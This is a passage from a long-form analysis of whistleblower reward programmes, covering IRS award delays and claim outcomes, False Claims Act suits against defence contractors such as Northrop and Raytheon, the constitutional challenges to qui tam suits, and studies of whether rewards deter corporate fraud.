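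The company may dispute the auditors' findings, first before the IRS's appeals office and then in court. If it loses, it has to pay, and some taxpayers take as long as the law allows. Once it has paid, it generally has two years to claim a refund. After that the Whistleblower Office can decide Daniel's award, although it may have begun assessing his contribution earlier. He can accept the proposed percentage or contest it in the Tax Court. If several whistleblowers share a case, a dispute by any one of them delays payment to all.

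The office waits because an award is a share of money that the government has collected and will keep. If it paid Daniel 25 per cent, or $1.5 million, as soon as the company handed over the $6 million, a court might later cut the bill to $2 million. Daniel's share would then be $500,000, and the IRS would have to ask him to return $1 million that he might already have spent. Waiting protects the government from this risk, but Daniel bears the whole cost of the delay.

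Automatic budget cuts, which took 5.7 per cent of awards in fiscal 2024, would reduce his $1.5 million to about $1.41 million. If money is worth 3 per cent less to him for each year he waits, as it was for Ruth, the reduced award is worth about $1.03 million today if it arrives after 10.87 years. If he has lost his job and is borrowing at 10 per cent, it is worth about $500,000.

Faster processing by the Whistleblower Office would shorten waits only a little, because its own work accounted for 1.09 years, about a tenth, of the average wait for compulsory awards in fiscal 2024. Audits, appeals, lawsuits, collection and the refund period took up most of the rest. A law passed during the pandemic further delayed some cases by letting companies set losses from 2018, 2019 and 2020 against profits from up to five years earlier, which reopened tax bills that had seemed final.

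The office can shorten the wait by splitting a claim into parts. If Daniel had also reported a subsidiary, and the subsidiary paid without contesting the bill, the office could pay him for that part while the parent company's case continued. Such early payments made up $109.4 million of the $123.5 million that the office awarded in fiscal 2024. Average waits fell slightly that year, from 11.29 years for compulsory awards and 10.37 for discretionary ones in fiscal 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS whistleblower claims processing far too slow, say practitioners*.

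Congress may add some compensation for delay. Mondaq's *IRS Whistleblower Program Reform* reports that the House Ways and Means Committee unanimously approved a bill to pay interest on awards that remain unpaid 12 months after the IRS collects the money. That interest would not compensate Daniel for the years of audit and appeal before collection. The bill would also let whistleblowers go to the Tax Court anonymously and have the court consider their awards afresh, instead of only deciding whether the IRS abused its discretion.

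### Eight billion dollars in nineteen years

In July 2026 the IRS (2026) said that whistleblowers' information had helped it recover more than $8 billion since 2007, and that it had paid them more than $1.4 billion. That is about 17 cents in awards for each dollar collected. In June 2025 the totals were $7.5 billion collected and more than $1.3 billion paid, according to *IRS adds its support to informant protections on National Whistleblower Day*, on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. The programme therefore seems to bring in roughly half a billion dollars a year, though this is very approximate because the totals are rounded.

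In fiscal 2024, the latest year with a detailed breakdown, the office paid 105 awards worth $123.5 million, based on $474.7 million collected. Only 21 were compulsory, but they accounted for $120.5 million, an average of $5.7 million each. The other 84 averaged about $36,000, which would not have covered a year's lost salary for most people in Ruth's or Daniel's position.

Annual award totals vary widely because so few awards are large. The IRS paid $61.4 million in 418 awards in fiscal 2016 and $312.2 million in 217 awards in fiscal 2018. A high total may only reflect the end of a few old disputes, so the totals are a poor guide to whether the programme is improving.

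Federal tax receipts were about $5.1 trillion in fiscal 2024. The money collected through the tips that earned awards that year equalled only about 9 cents for every $1,000 of those receipts, and the IRS had collected much of it in earlier years. Audits are a fairer comparison, and they brought in $10 billion in fiscal 2024. The whistleblower money equalled about 5 per cent of that, though some of it is probably counted in both figures because auditors act on the tips.

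Americans fail to pay an estimated $696 billion in tax each year, according to KMUW's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Everything the programme has recovered since 2007 equals just over 1 per cent of one year's unpaid tax. This comparison leaves out tax that people paid in full because they feared being reported, which cannot be measured from collections.

### Why most claims fail

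The Whistleblower Office opened 14,926 claims in fiscal 2024, but it counts one claim for each taxpayer a whistleblower names. The claims came from 5,660 submissions by about 4,500 people. Some people have sent hundreds of claims based entirely on public information, and others keep resubmitting information that the IRS has told them it can't pursue.

The office also closed 13,221 claims that year, denying or rejecting 92 per cent and paying 5 per cent. Most of the rest were anonymous submissions or administrative closures.

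| Outcome of closed claims, fiscal 2024 | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Denied: nothing the IRS could act on | 9,651 | 73% |
| Denied: valid, but too small to justify the resources | 1,451 | 11% |
| Paid | 700 | 5% |
| Denied: valid, but too little time left to assess the tax | 613 | 5% |
| Denied: sent for action, but auditors did not start | 230 | 2% |
| Denied: audit made no change on the issue reported | 128 | 1% |
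| Other | 448 | 3% |

Many of the claims in the 73 per cent may have been worthless, which would support critics who say that rewards attract such tips. But the category is a poor guide to whether the informants were honest. A truthful employee who knows that her employer keeps two sets of books, but cannot say which figures are false, may also give the IRS nothing to act on.

The second and fourth rows are more troubling. In 2,064 cases, nearly three times the number paid, the IRS accepted that the whistleblower had raised a legitimate issue but did nothing because it lacked either the resources or the time. Most of these cases involved small sums, so not all were great losses to the Treasury. But a whistleblower cannot easily tell beforehand whether her case will be big enough, and she runs the same risk of being fired either way.

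At the end of fiscal 2024, 31,852 claims were still open, 1,717 more than a year earlier. About 13,000 of them were waiting for a related claim to finish. Some of the delay is because the IRS had assessed several billion dollars after tips but not yet collected it, and the IRS Whistleblower Office was monitoring those collections. The IRS will never collect some of that money. Among the claims closed that year, it had run out of time to collect $38.3 million, which would have earned whistleblowers between $5.75 million and $11.5 million.

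### The banker who went to prison

The programme's most famous informant, the UBS banker Bradley Birkenfeld, received his award much faster than average. He worked in Geneva, helping rich Americans hide money from the IRS. In 2007, soon after Congress made large awards compulsory, he went to the American authorities and described how the bank recruited its clients and kept their accounts secret.

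UBS settled with the Justice Department in February 2009. It admitted helping Americans evade tax, paid $780 million and handed over the names of some account holders, a serious breach in Swiss bank secrecy. Birkenfeld had pleaded guilty in 2008 to conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors acknowledged that they had learned a lot from him but said he had concealed his dealings with his own largest client. In August 2009 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He left prison in August 2012, and the IRS announced his $104 million award the next month.

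He waited about five years, less than half the recent average, largely because the bank settled quickly rather than contest its bill for years. His award made up more than four-fifths of the $125.4 million that the IRS paid to whistleblowers in fiscal 2012.

Birkenfeld's case supports Pacella's point that accomplices often have the most important evidence. A junior clerk at UBS might have noticed odd transfers, but a banker who travelled to meet the clients knew who they were and what the bank had promised them.

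The case also showed accomplices that reporting could put them in prison. The Whistleblower Office decides awards, while prosecutors decide whom to charge, and an award does not bring immunity. Suppose a banker expects $2 million from reporting but sees a one-in-five chance of a prison term that he would pay $15 million to avoid. The expected cost of prison is $3 million, so he stays silent. Prosecutors could change his mind by promising leniency in return for a full confession, without the IRS increasing the reward.

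Paying accomplices could also encourage them to let a scheme run for a few more years before reporting it, because awards grow with the tax collected. Treasury regulations, like the SEC's rules, let the office lower the percentage for a whistleblower who delayed. But where an award is compulsory, the office cannot go below 15 per cent unless, for example, the whistleblower planned and initiated the evasion. If the unpaid tax doubles while he waits, 15 per cent of the larger sum equals 30 per cent of the original one.

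### Twelve years of rewards without protection

Federal law did not specifically protect tax whistleblowers from retaliation until July 2019. For the programme's first twelve years, the IRS could offer them money and keep their names confidential, but employees had no claim under tax law if their boss found out and retaliated. Some could use other statutes. For example, an accountant at a public company might have invoked Sarbanes-Oxley if the tax fraud also misled shareholders, but one at a family business could not.

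The 2019 law gives an employee 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. It also requires the IRS to tell whistleblowers when it refers their claim for audit and when the taxpayer pays, and to answer questions about progress. Before the law, a whistleblower could go years hearing almost nothing, because tax records are confidential. In fiscal 2024 the IRS sent 94 per cent of the audit notices on time, but only 70 per cent of the payment notices.

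The IRS Whistleblower Office says tax secrecy law still limits what it can share with the Labor Department in retaliation cases, and it has asked Congress for a clear exception. Without one, an employee may struggle to use IRS records to support her account of what she reported and when.

We can't yet tell whether protection has improved the tips. The average compulsory award paid in 2024 was for a claim filed around 2013, six years before the 2019 law introduced the protection. Submissions fell from 6,455 in fiscal 2023 to 5,660 in fiscal 2024. The 2024 figure was still 14 per cent above the average of the previous four years, but those years also came after the law, so they don't provide a comparison with the period before it.

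### More tips, fewer auditors

The Government Accountability Office warned in 2015 that slow processing and poor communication might discourage tax whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Office responded to such criticism partly by growing from 49 employees to 84 in fiscal 2024, though some of these came from another division.

Staffing cuts in 2025 reversed part of that growth. The Whistleblower Office shrank from 94 staff to 74 between January and December, a fall of 21 per cent, according to the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The divisions it depends on lost larger shares of their staff, with falls of 38 per cent in the division that audits small businesses and the self-employed, 26 per cent in the one that audits large companies, and 29 per cent in the appeals office. Since the Whistleblower Office's own work accounts for only about a tenth of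 the waiting time, the losses in these other divisions will probably delay awards more than the office's own losses.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS's auditor, found that revenue from audits fell from $10 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025 after mass layoffs, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The IRS opened 26 per cent fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000 and 30 per cent fewer of partnerships, both likely targets for an insider's tip. It opened 17 per cent more audits of large corporations, and the inspector general noted that revenue could recover as long-running cases close. Total tax receipts rose by 4.2 per cent, so the fall in audit revenue is not visible in the total.

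Meanwhile the IRS has made reporting easier by letting whistleblowers file Form 211 from a phone, and it says submissions have reached "unprecedented levels". It presents this as a success, but extra tips need people to investigate them. If auditors can pursue 1,500 of 15,000 claims a year, each claim has a 10 per cent chance of being pursued. If claims rise to 20,000 and the audit staff shrinks by a third, auditors can pursue 1,000, and the chance falls to 5 per cent. In the formula for Ruth's decision, this halves both *q*, the chance that a report helps to stop the wrongdoing, and *s*, the chance of an award, although the award percentage set by law stays the same.

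As at the SEC, award figures will be slow to show such a decline. Award totals could stay high, or even set a record, while the IRS ignores more of the tips it receives. The number of valid claims it turns away for lack of resources would be a much earlier warning.

### Britain starts paying

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, opened a reward scheme modelled on the American one in November 2025. It offers 15 to 30 per cent of the extra tax collected when a tip brings in at least £1.5 million. HMRC had long been able to pay informants, but the sums were small and it did not publish a percentage scale. The IRS says it is assisting the new scheme.

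The British scheme is less generous than its percentages suggest. It excludes penalties and interest, so at 25 per cent Daniel would receive $1 million of the $4 million in tax, compared with $1.5 million in the United States. Payment is also at HMRC's discretion, even above the threshold. In the United States, an informant whose claim meets the conditions has a legal right to at least 15 per cent in most cases and can ask a court to enforce it.

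Britain, however, introduced protection before the scheme. A worker who reports tax evasion to HMRC can rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, so the scheme's first informants have a protection that Americans lacked for twelve years.

HMRC also has to collect the tax before it can pay a share of it. If large British tax disputes last as long as American ones, HMRC will pay few of the biggest rewards before the mid-2030s.

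## What has the False Claims Act uncovered in defence contracting?

Someone who knows of fraud on the armed forces can take it to court herself, unlike a tax informant, who can do nothing if officials ignore her tip. Between October 1986 and September 2025, suits begun by private relators led to about $4.8 billion in settlements and judgments over fraud on the Defense Department, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. That is 62 per cent of the government's total winnings under the False Claims Act in defence matters.

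### A law that Congress switched off and on again

The 1863 Act gave the relator half of what the court awarded. In 1943 the Supreme Court let a man pursue a suit he had allegedly copied from a criminal indictment, and Congress responded the same year by barring suits based on information the government already had. Courts applied the bar even to people who had supplied that information themselves, and qui tam suits nearly stopped. In 1986, after scandals over what the military paid for spare parts, Congress replaced the bar with a narrower one, tripled the damages, raised the relator's share to its present level and banned retaliation.

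Congress barred most relators from suing for four decades and then let them sue again, which created a kind of natural experiment. Relators filed 21 defence suits in fiscal 1987 and 88 in fiscal 1995. The defence budget was shrinking for much of that time, so growth in military spending cannot explain the rise.

However, the number of new defence cases started by the Justice Department itself fell from 236 to 54 over the same years, and the total, including whistleblowers' cases, fell from 257 to 142. Whistleblowers may have brought some cases that officials would otherwise have started, or the official campaign against procurement fraud may have faded for other reasons, with whistleblowers' cases making up for part of the decline. The test also cannot separate the effect of larger rewards from those of tripled damages and the ban on retaliation, because Congress introduced all three together.

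The next table compares defence with health care, using the department's figures. These are annual averages, not adjusted for inflation. "Recoveries" means settlements and judgments, including judgments that a company is still appealing.

| Fiscal years | Defence qui tam suits | Health care qui tam suits | Defence recoveries | Health care recoveries | Share of defence recoveries from qui tam suits |
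|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1996 | 54 | 44 | $205 million | $91 million | 40% |
| 1997–2006 | 53 | 242 | $176 million | $1.08 billion | 47% |
| 2007–2016 | 49 | 383 | $175 million | $2.26 billion | 79% |
| 2017–2025 | 36 | 421 | $241 million | $2.85 billion | 83% |

In the first decade, defence produced more suits and more money than health care. Since then, health care's totals have grown enormously, while defence suits have fallen by a third. Defence recoveries have been roughly steady in nominal terms but have dropped after inflation. Two settlements, of $377 million in 2023 and $428 million in 2025, account for more than a third of the money in the last row.

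In *Government Contracts Enforcement*, Holland & Knight lawyers Mocho, Fuentes and Supple (2026) suggest that defence cases have become rarer because contractors comply better and supervise themselves more closely. That would reflect well on the Act, but cases would also become rarer if contractors hid fraud better or if potential relators had become more afraid. Public spending on health care has also grown, and it goes to many thousands of hospitals, clinics and pharmacies, whereas a few large companies do much of the defence work.

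### What the record year contains

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* (January 2026) reports the highest annual total in the Act's history. Health care made up more than $5.7 billion of it, and whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 new suits.

Much of the total for fiscal year 2025 may never be collected. The law firm Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that six cases supplied nearly 60 per cent of the total, and that companies are appealing against judgments worth more than $2.8 billion in three of them. The department's fact sheet, *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments*, describes three health care judgments and verdicts that add up to this sum: $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, $948.8 million against the pharmacy Omnicare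 and its parent CVS, and $289 million against CVS Caremark. Without them the year's total would be about $4 billion, less than the department reported in 2012, 2014, 2016 or 2021.

Relators are paid out of money the government has received. Their awards fell from 18 per cent of the sums won in qui tam suits in fiscal 2024 to 6 per cent in fiscal 2025, which confirms that the government has not collected everything it announced. Even the Anti-Fraud Coalition, which has reason to celebrate, cautions in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* that the 2025 total includes large judgments on which the government has not yet recovered anything.

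Defence is less exposed to this problem, because most of its total came from settlements. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026), puts 2025 defence recoveries at nearly $634 million, more than six times the previous year's and just short of the 2006 record of $640 million. Relators contributed little to the 2006 record, since the government's own cases brought in 92 per cent of it. Without a single settlement with Raytheon, the 2025 total would have been about $206 million.

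### The auditor and the test engineer

In 1989 James Holzrichter, an auditor at Northrop's Defense Systems Division in Rolling Meadows, Illinois, and Rex Robinson, a test engineer there, sued the company, alleging false charges to the government. According to Holzrichter's account in Fraud Conference News' *Sentinel James Holzrichter Prevailed 17½ Years in Defense Contractor Qui Tam Case*, his superiors had told him not to report a half-million-dollar discrepancy because the sum did not matter to a company that size. He spent the next year smuggling out copies of documents that pointed to much larger sums. Then an employee of the U.S. attorney's office called him at work and asked whether he would wear a hidden microphone at his next meeting. The call exposed him, and he left soon afterwards.

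Judges can extend the 60-day seal on a relator's complaint for good cause, and in a complicated case they may do so repeatedly. The Justice Department then decides whether to intervene, or join the case. In the early 1990s it declined to join the Northrop case, so Holzrichter and Robinson had to continue without it.

The department can change its mind if it shows good cause, and in this case it joined in 2001 and filed its own complaint. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the government alleged that Northrop had lied to obtain a $254 million contract for a radar-jamming device for the B-2 bomber and had then submitted false claims for payment. The military later cancelled the contract. The plaintiffs sought $369 million in damages, which the court could have tripled.

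In March 2005 Northrop agreed to pay $62 million. The Chicago U.S. Attorney's Office (2005) announced that $12.4 million of it, or 20 per cent, would go to Holzrichter and to Robinson's estate. (Fraud Conference News gives the settlement as $134 million, which does not match the official release.) An earlier Los Angeles Times article, *Northrop Lied to U.S., Papers Say*, reported that Northrop had laid Robinson off and that he had been living in a trailer before his death. Holzrichter, who had taken disability leave, was sweeping driveways and delivering newspapers.

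The case recovered money that the government had declined to pursue a decade earlier. But neither man was sure of being paid at the time, and a rational employee who knew what would happen might well have said nothing.

### What Raytheon told its negotiators

The Raytheon settlement of October 2024 concerned prices. The Pentagon often buys a weapon from the only company that makes it, so it cannot rely on competing bids to keep the price down. Instead, the company has to disclose its expected costs, and the two sides agree on a price that covers them and leaves a reasonable profit.

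Suppose a company says a batch of missiles will cost it $100 million to make, and the Pentagon allows a 10 per cent profit and pays $110 million. If the company's own records already showed a cost of $90 million, its real profit is $20 million, or 22 per cent. Lawyers call this defective pricing. The missiles may be perfect and every invoice may match the contract, so finding the fraud means comparing the quoted cost with the company's records. The company's own estimators, buyers and accountants are best placed to see both figures, which makes this kind of fraud easier for an insider to find than for an auditor.

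The Department of Justice alleged that Raytheon gave false cost and pricing data when negotiating numerous contracts and billed twice on a weapons maintenance contract. Raytheon paid $428 million to settle these claims. The department calls it the second-largest procurement fraud case in its history.

The department's tables must count the $428 million Raytheon settlement as a qui tam case, since its non-qui tam defence cases that year came to only $100 million. Yet relators seem to have uncovered only part of the conduct. A relator receives a share only of the money that her own claims account for, and in fiscal 2025 relators in all the defence suits that the government joined received $22.1 million in total. Even if the whole sum had gone to a Raytheon relator at the minimum rate of 15 per cent, it would correspond to about $147 million, roughly a third of the settlement. Unless the government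 pays some of the award in a later year, most of the settlement came from conduct that the department established by other means.

Relators' suits have produced 83 per cent of defence recoveries since 2017, but that figure probably overstates what relators revealed. A suit can lead investigators to examine a company's books and find much more than the relator reported.

### A false score

Contractors that handle sensitive military information have to meet a technical standard for protecting it and report a score showing how many of the required controls they have in place. One contractor, MORSECORP, submitted an incorrect score. After a cybersecurity consultant told the company about the error, it neither corrected the score promptly nor informed the government. It also used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met the contract's security requirements. MORSECORP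 agreed to pay $4.6 million.

The best-known whistleblower suit of this type was against Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker. Brian Markus, its former director of cybersecurity, accused it of misrepresenting its compliance with the security rules in its Defense Department and NASA contracts. He took the case to trial himself, and the company settled in 2022 for $9 million.

In these cases the government did not need to show that a foreign spy had stolen anything, because it had paid for work by a contractor that met the standard and the contractor had falsely claimed to meet it. A director of cybersecurity knows that such a claim is false long before an attack reveals it. The Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, and annual cybersecurity recoveries had more than tripled in each of the previous two years. The 2025 total is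 a small part of the $6.8 billion recovered under the Act that year, and not all of the settlements concerned the military, but the growth shows that the Act can be used against false statements about safety precautions as well as false invoices.

The Act applies to such a statement only when it is false and the government has paid in reliance on it. MORSECORP was liable because it had promised to meet the standard and misreported its score. A contractor with equally weak security but no such promise in its contract would not have made a false statement.

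Companies sometimes report their own misconduct. The parent of DRI Relays told the government that DRI had skipped required tests on electrical relays and sockets while charging for military-grade parts, and DRI paid $15.7 million. The Justice Department seeks less money from companies that disclose their own misconduct, so an employer who has just heard from an engineer like Ruth has a financial reason to report the problem before she does.

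### Do relators bring weak or copied suits?

Critics say the promise of a share attracts people with weak claims and people who copy what others have found. Congress restricted suits in 1943 because of the second problem. Under current law, a suit cannot repeat facts that are already public unless the relator is an original source of them, so the man who allegedly copied an indictment would probably lose today. Only the first relator to file can sue over a given fraud.

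Weak claims are harder to exclude, and the best evidence on them is how suits fare after the Justice Department has screened them. In defence, 92 per cent of the money from qui tam suits has come from cases that the government joined or otherwise pursued. Cases it declined have produced only $390 million since 1986, just over half of it in two years, 2001 and 2023.

This pattern suggests that the department recognises strong cases, but it would also appear if the department's help made cases strong, because a company facing the Justice Department knows that its opponent can afford a long trial. The Northrop suit went on for more than a decade before the government joined, then settled within four years. The relators may also have gathered better evidence by 2001, so this one case cannot show which explanation is right, but it does show that a case the department turns down is not always worthless.

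Suits that the government declined to join have occasionally been very valuable. In fiscal 2025 they accounted for $2.3 billion across all fields. The law firm Ropes & Gray calculates that about $1.8 billion of that came from two health care suits that the relators took to trial alone. The companies are appealing both judgments.

Most of the fraud suits that Dey and colleagues studied never reached a settlement, and even a failed suit takes up officials' time. The recent surge in suits makes this more pressing. Nearly two-thirds of the suits filed in fiscal 2025 concerned neither health care nor defence, and some relators now look for fraud by searching public data, with no inside knowledge. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced an initiative for these "data miners". Defence has seen little of the surge, with new suits rising from 33 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, probably because the evidence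 of procurement fraud is in company records that outsiders can't search.

The Justice Department can also end a suit it considers harmful, even one it earlier declined to join. Brook Jackson worked for a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and she sued over the scientific integrity of the trials. The government first left her to pursue the case, then asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be expensive to litigate. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. Willett (2026), the judge who gave the ruling, wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that a relator may bring the suit, "but the claims remain the Government's to control". The following month, Briseño (2026) reported in *4th Circ. Backs DOJ Move To End Defense Parts FCA Suit* that another appeals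 court had allowed the government to end a suit accusing several defence contractors of selling replacement parts at inflated prices.

The department can use this power to stop a baseless suit, despite the criticism that nobody can. The power also makes relators depend on the government's goodwill more than their right to sue suggests. The department can use it against a true claim that would embarrass the agency that signed the contract or conflict with the administration's aims. Judges give the government a great deal of latitude in these decisions.

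### When the evidence is secret

Many of the most expensive defence programmes are classified, which limits who can know about a fraud and what they can do about it. A court seal keeps a complaint from the defendant and the public, but it does not authorise the court to hold classified information. A relator who put classified facts in an ordinary filing could be committing a crime, and her lawyer may lack the clearance to hear what she knows. The government can also claim that a trial would expose state secrets, and a judge who agrees may have to end the case.

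Robert Ferro's suit shows that a secret case can succeed. Ferro was an electrical engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research laboratory that was evaluating a transistor for the Pentagon. TRW, which Northrop later bought, had made the transistors for reconnaissance satellites. According to the Justice Department (2009), TRW failed to test and qualify some of them properly between 1992 and 2002, and both companies misrepresented the transistors' reliability and hid important facts from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the satellites.

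Ferro took his findings to the government and later hired a law firm, which filed a suit in 2002. According to his lawyers' account, Phillips & Cohen's *Largest defense contractor whistleblower case*, the Justice Department dealt with the secrecy by building secure facilities for this case alone, two on the East Coast and one on the West Coast. Many of the issues could be discussed only there.

The case took seven years and ended in April 2009, when Northrop agreed to pay $325 million. Ferro received $48.7 million, almost exactly the minimum share of 15 per cent. On the same day, the government agreed to pay Northrop $325 million to settle an unrelated claim, and the company said that the two settlements would have no material effect on its finances, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported. Northrop therefore paid almost nothing on balance, and Ferro's award in effect came from the Treasury.

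Ferro's suit needed official help that anyone would find hard to obtain alone. If the department had declined the case, he would have had to find cleared lawyers and a secure room, and persuade the government to let him use its secrets against one of its own suppliers. A relator in a classified programme therefore depends on the department much more than Holzrichter did.

Such employees also have less protection. The defence contractor statute does not cover intelligence work, although the False Claims Act's own ban on retaliation has no such exception. Phillips & Cohen note that a company cannot use a non-disclosure agreement to block a suit. However, the government can still withdraw an employee's security clearance, which may end her career. The figures for defence recoveries are therefore least informative about the programmes where outsiders have the fewest other ways to find fraud.

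### Can a private person sue for the United States?

In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several insurers under the Act. She alleged that they had exaggerated patients' illnesses to get higher payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, of a federal court in Florida, dismissed the case because she considered whistleblowers' right to sue on the government's behalf unconstitutional. Her reasoning threatened every qui tam suit, including those against defence contractors.

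Mizelle relied on the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which requires the president, a head of department or a court to appoint federal officers. She reasoned that someone who decides whom to sue in the name of the United States, and on what theory, exercises an officer's power. She wrote that "Zafirov appointed herself. This she may not do", as quoted in National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025). Defendants across the country began to make the same argument, but the only other ruling in their favour also came from Mizelle.

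On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for the region, overturned the judge's decision. It held that a relator is not an officer because she does not occupy a "continuing position". According to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, the court gave three reasons: a relator's role lasts only as long as one case, only the attorney general can take it over if she drops out, and she receives a single payment if she wins, not a salary. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the argument that relators are officers, and none has accepted it.

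The ruling leaves open a stronger objection. Article II of the Constitution vests executive power in the president and requires him to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed. Defendants say he cannot do so if private people run lawsuits on the country's behalf. The Eleventh Circuit sent this question back to Mizelle without deciding it, so she may issue the next ruling in the case.

The government has defended qui tam suits, but National Law Review's *Zafirov Update* notes that it also said the arrangement would raise "substantial questions" under these clauses if it were new. That position is hard to reconcile with its successful argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Federal Trade Commission's independence violated Article II, even though Congress had established that independence in 1914. If an old statute can violate the Constitution, the Act's age does not protect it.

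The dismissals of Jackson's suit and the spare parts suit may help other relators here, because the claim that relators have taken a power away from the president is weaker the more freely the government can end their suits.

Three Supreme Court justices have said that they doubt the constitutionality of the Act's qui tam provisions or want to examine it, and it takes four to accept a case. The Court has less reason to take one while the appeals courts agree. The Third Circuit has heard the issue in the appeal over the $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, but it has referred that case to mediation, which could end it without a ruling. The Fifth Circuit upheld the provisions in 2001, but some of its judges now want to reconsider, and the issue is before that court again.

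Whistleblowers filed more than 780 suits in roughly the first half of fiscal 2026, a pace that would set another annual record if it continued.

If the Supreme Court struck down relators' right to sue, the government could still bring its own fraud cases, and Congress could still pay people for information, as it does through the SEC and the IRS. The financial loss in defence might look small, because suits that the government declined have produced only 8 per cent of what relators' defence suits have won. But a sealed complaint also obliges the Justice Department to investigate and decide, whereas officials may leave a tip unread. Without the right to sue, relators like Holzrichter and Robinson could not have continued after the government declined their case, and the Northrop case would have ended in the early 1990s.

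## Does the threat of being reported prevent wrongdoing?

Companies seem to cheat somewhat less when an insider can earn money by reporting them. Researchers have found signs of this in company accounts, corporate tax and Medicare billing. The size of the effect is uncertain, and almost nobody has tested what effect banning retaliation has when there is no reward.

The money that relators have won for the Defense Department came from frauds that contractors had already committed, so it does not measure how much wrongdoing the threat of a report prevents. Researchers mostly estimate this deterrent effect with difference-in-differences.

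### How the comparison works

Suppose state A starts paying informants who report corporate tax evasion, and its neighbour, state B, does not. The table shows the average share of profits that companies pay in state tax.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 5.0% | 5.6% | +0.6 |
| State B | 5.2% | 5.5% | +0.3 |

Someone who looked only at state A would credit the law with the whole rise of 0.6 points, although payments also rose in state B, where nothing had changed. Someone who compared the two states after the law would find a gap of only 0.1 points, because companies in state A started lower. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

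effect = (5.6 − 5.0) − (5.5 − 5.2) = 0.3 percentage points

This is right only if payments in state A would also have risen by 0.3 points without the law. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether payments in the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If payments by state A's companies had been rising by 0.3 points more than the other group's in every earlier period, the law probably did nothing.

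The estimate can also be too low. Some companies in state B may operate in both states or expect their own legislature to copy the law. If concern about the law caused 0.1 of the 0.3-point rise in state B, the true effect in state A was 0.4 points.

### Pension funds and company accounts

Dodd-Frank's whistleblower rewards began in 2011 for every public company in the United States, so Berger and Lee's *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) used state pension funds' shareholdings to identify a comparison group.

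By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims laws broad enough to cover financial fraud. If a pension fund run by one of these states owns shares in a company that falsifies its accounts, the company has arguably defrauded the state. A whistleblower who exposes it can then claim part of what the state recovers, wherever the company is based. Companies whose shares these funds held in 2008–2010 therefore already faced the risk of a paid informant, so they became the comparison group. The affected group was companies that first faced this risk in 2011.

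Berger and Lee measured the outcome with the F-score, which estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is to have misstated its results. The score is based on the company's performance, how it raises money, and its accruals (income and costs recorded before any cash changes hands). It correctly identifies about 70 per cent of companies that misstated their accounts.

The estimated probability of fraud in the affected group fell by 12 to 22 per cent relative to the comparison group, depending on the statistical model. If 10 in every 100 companies would otherwise have committed fraud, a fall of that size would leave about 8 or 9. The sample covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger teaches.

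Berger and Lee combine a 17 per cent fall in their fraud score, the middle of their range, with an estimate by Dyck and colleagues that 11.2 per cent of large public companies are committing fraud. They conclude that Dodd-Frank stopped about 1.9 per cent of large companies from committing fraud and saved shareholders 0.29 per cent of the companies' market value each year. This assumes that actual fraud fell by the same percentage as the score, and that large companies in general responded as the affected group did.

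The weakest assumption is that managers in the comparison group knew they were already at risk. Few executives follow which state pension funds hold their shares, and fewer would connect this with a lawsuit by an employee. If they did not know, the two groups were in the same position in 2011, and something else made their scores diverge.

The evidence on this point is mixed. Heemin Lee's earlier study, *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?* (2017), examined the state laws themselves and found that exposure to one reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 per cent. Laws that covered only fraud on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, had no such effect, as we would expect if managers were responding to the legal risk. But Lee also reasoned that managers would be more aware of the risk when the funds owned a larger stake, and the effect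 was no stronger in those cases.

*The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Wiedman and Zhu, 2023) also found that fraud in US companies' financial reports became significantly less likely after the programme began, even after controlling for other regulation. An earlier version, *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?* (Zhu and Wiedman, 2017), looked at aggressive reporting, which includes accounts that flatter a company without breaking any rule.

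Accruals help reveal such accounts. *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study that used a model relating changes in a company's accruals to its cash flows, revenue growth, and property and equipment. A large change that the model leaves unexplained suggests that managers are stretching the figures. It can also mean that customers are paying late, as many did during the financial crisis just before the programme began.

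### Tax: New York and Israel

Tax payments are a better outcome measure than a score, because a company that stops cheating pays more tax. In 2010 New York extended its own False Claims Act to cover tax. According to Law360, a legal news service, the extension applies only to taxpayers with income or sales above $1 million in the year, and only where the claimed damages exceed $350,000.

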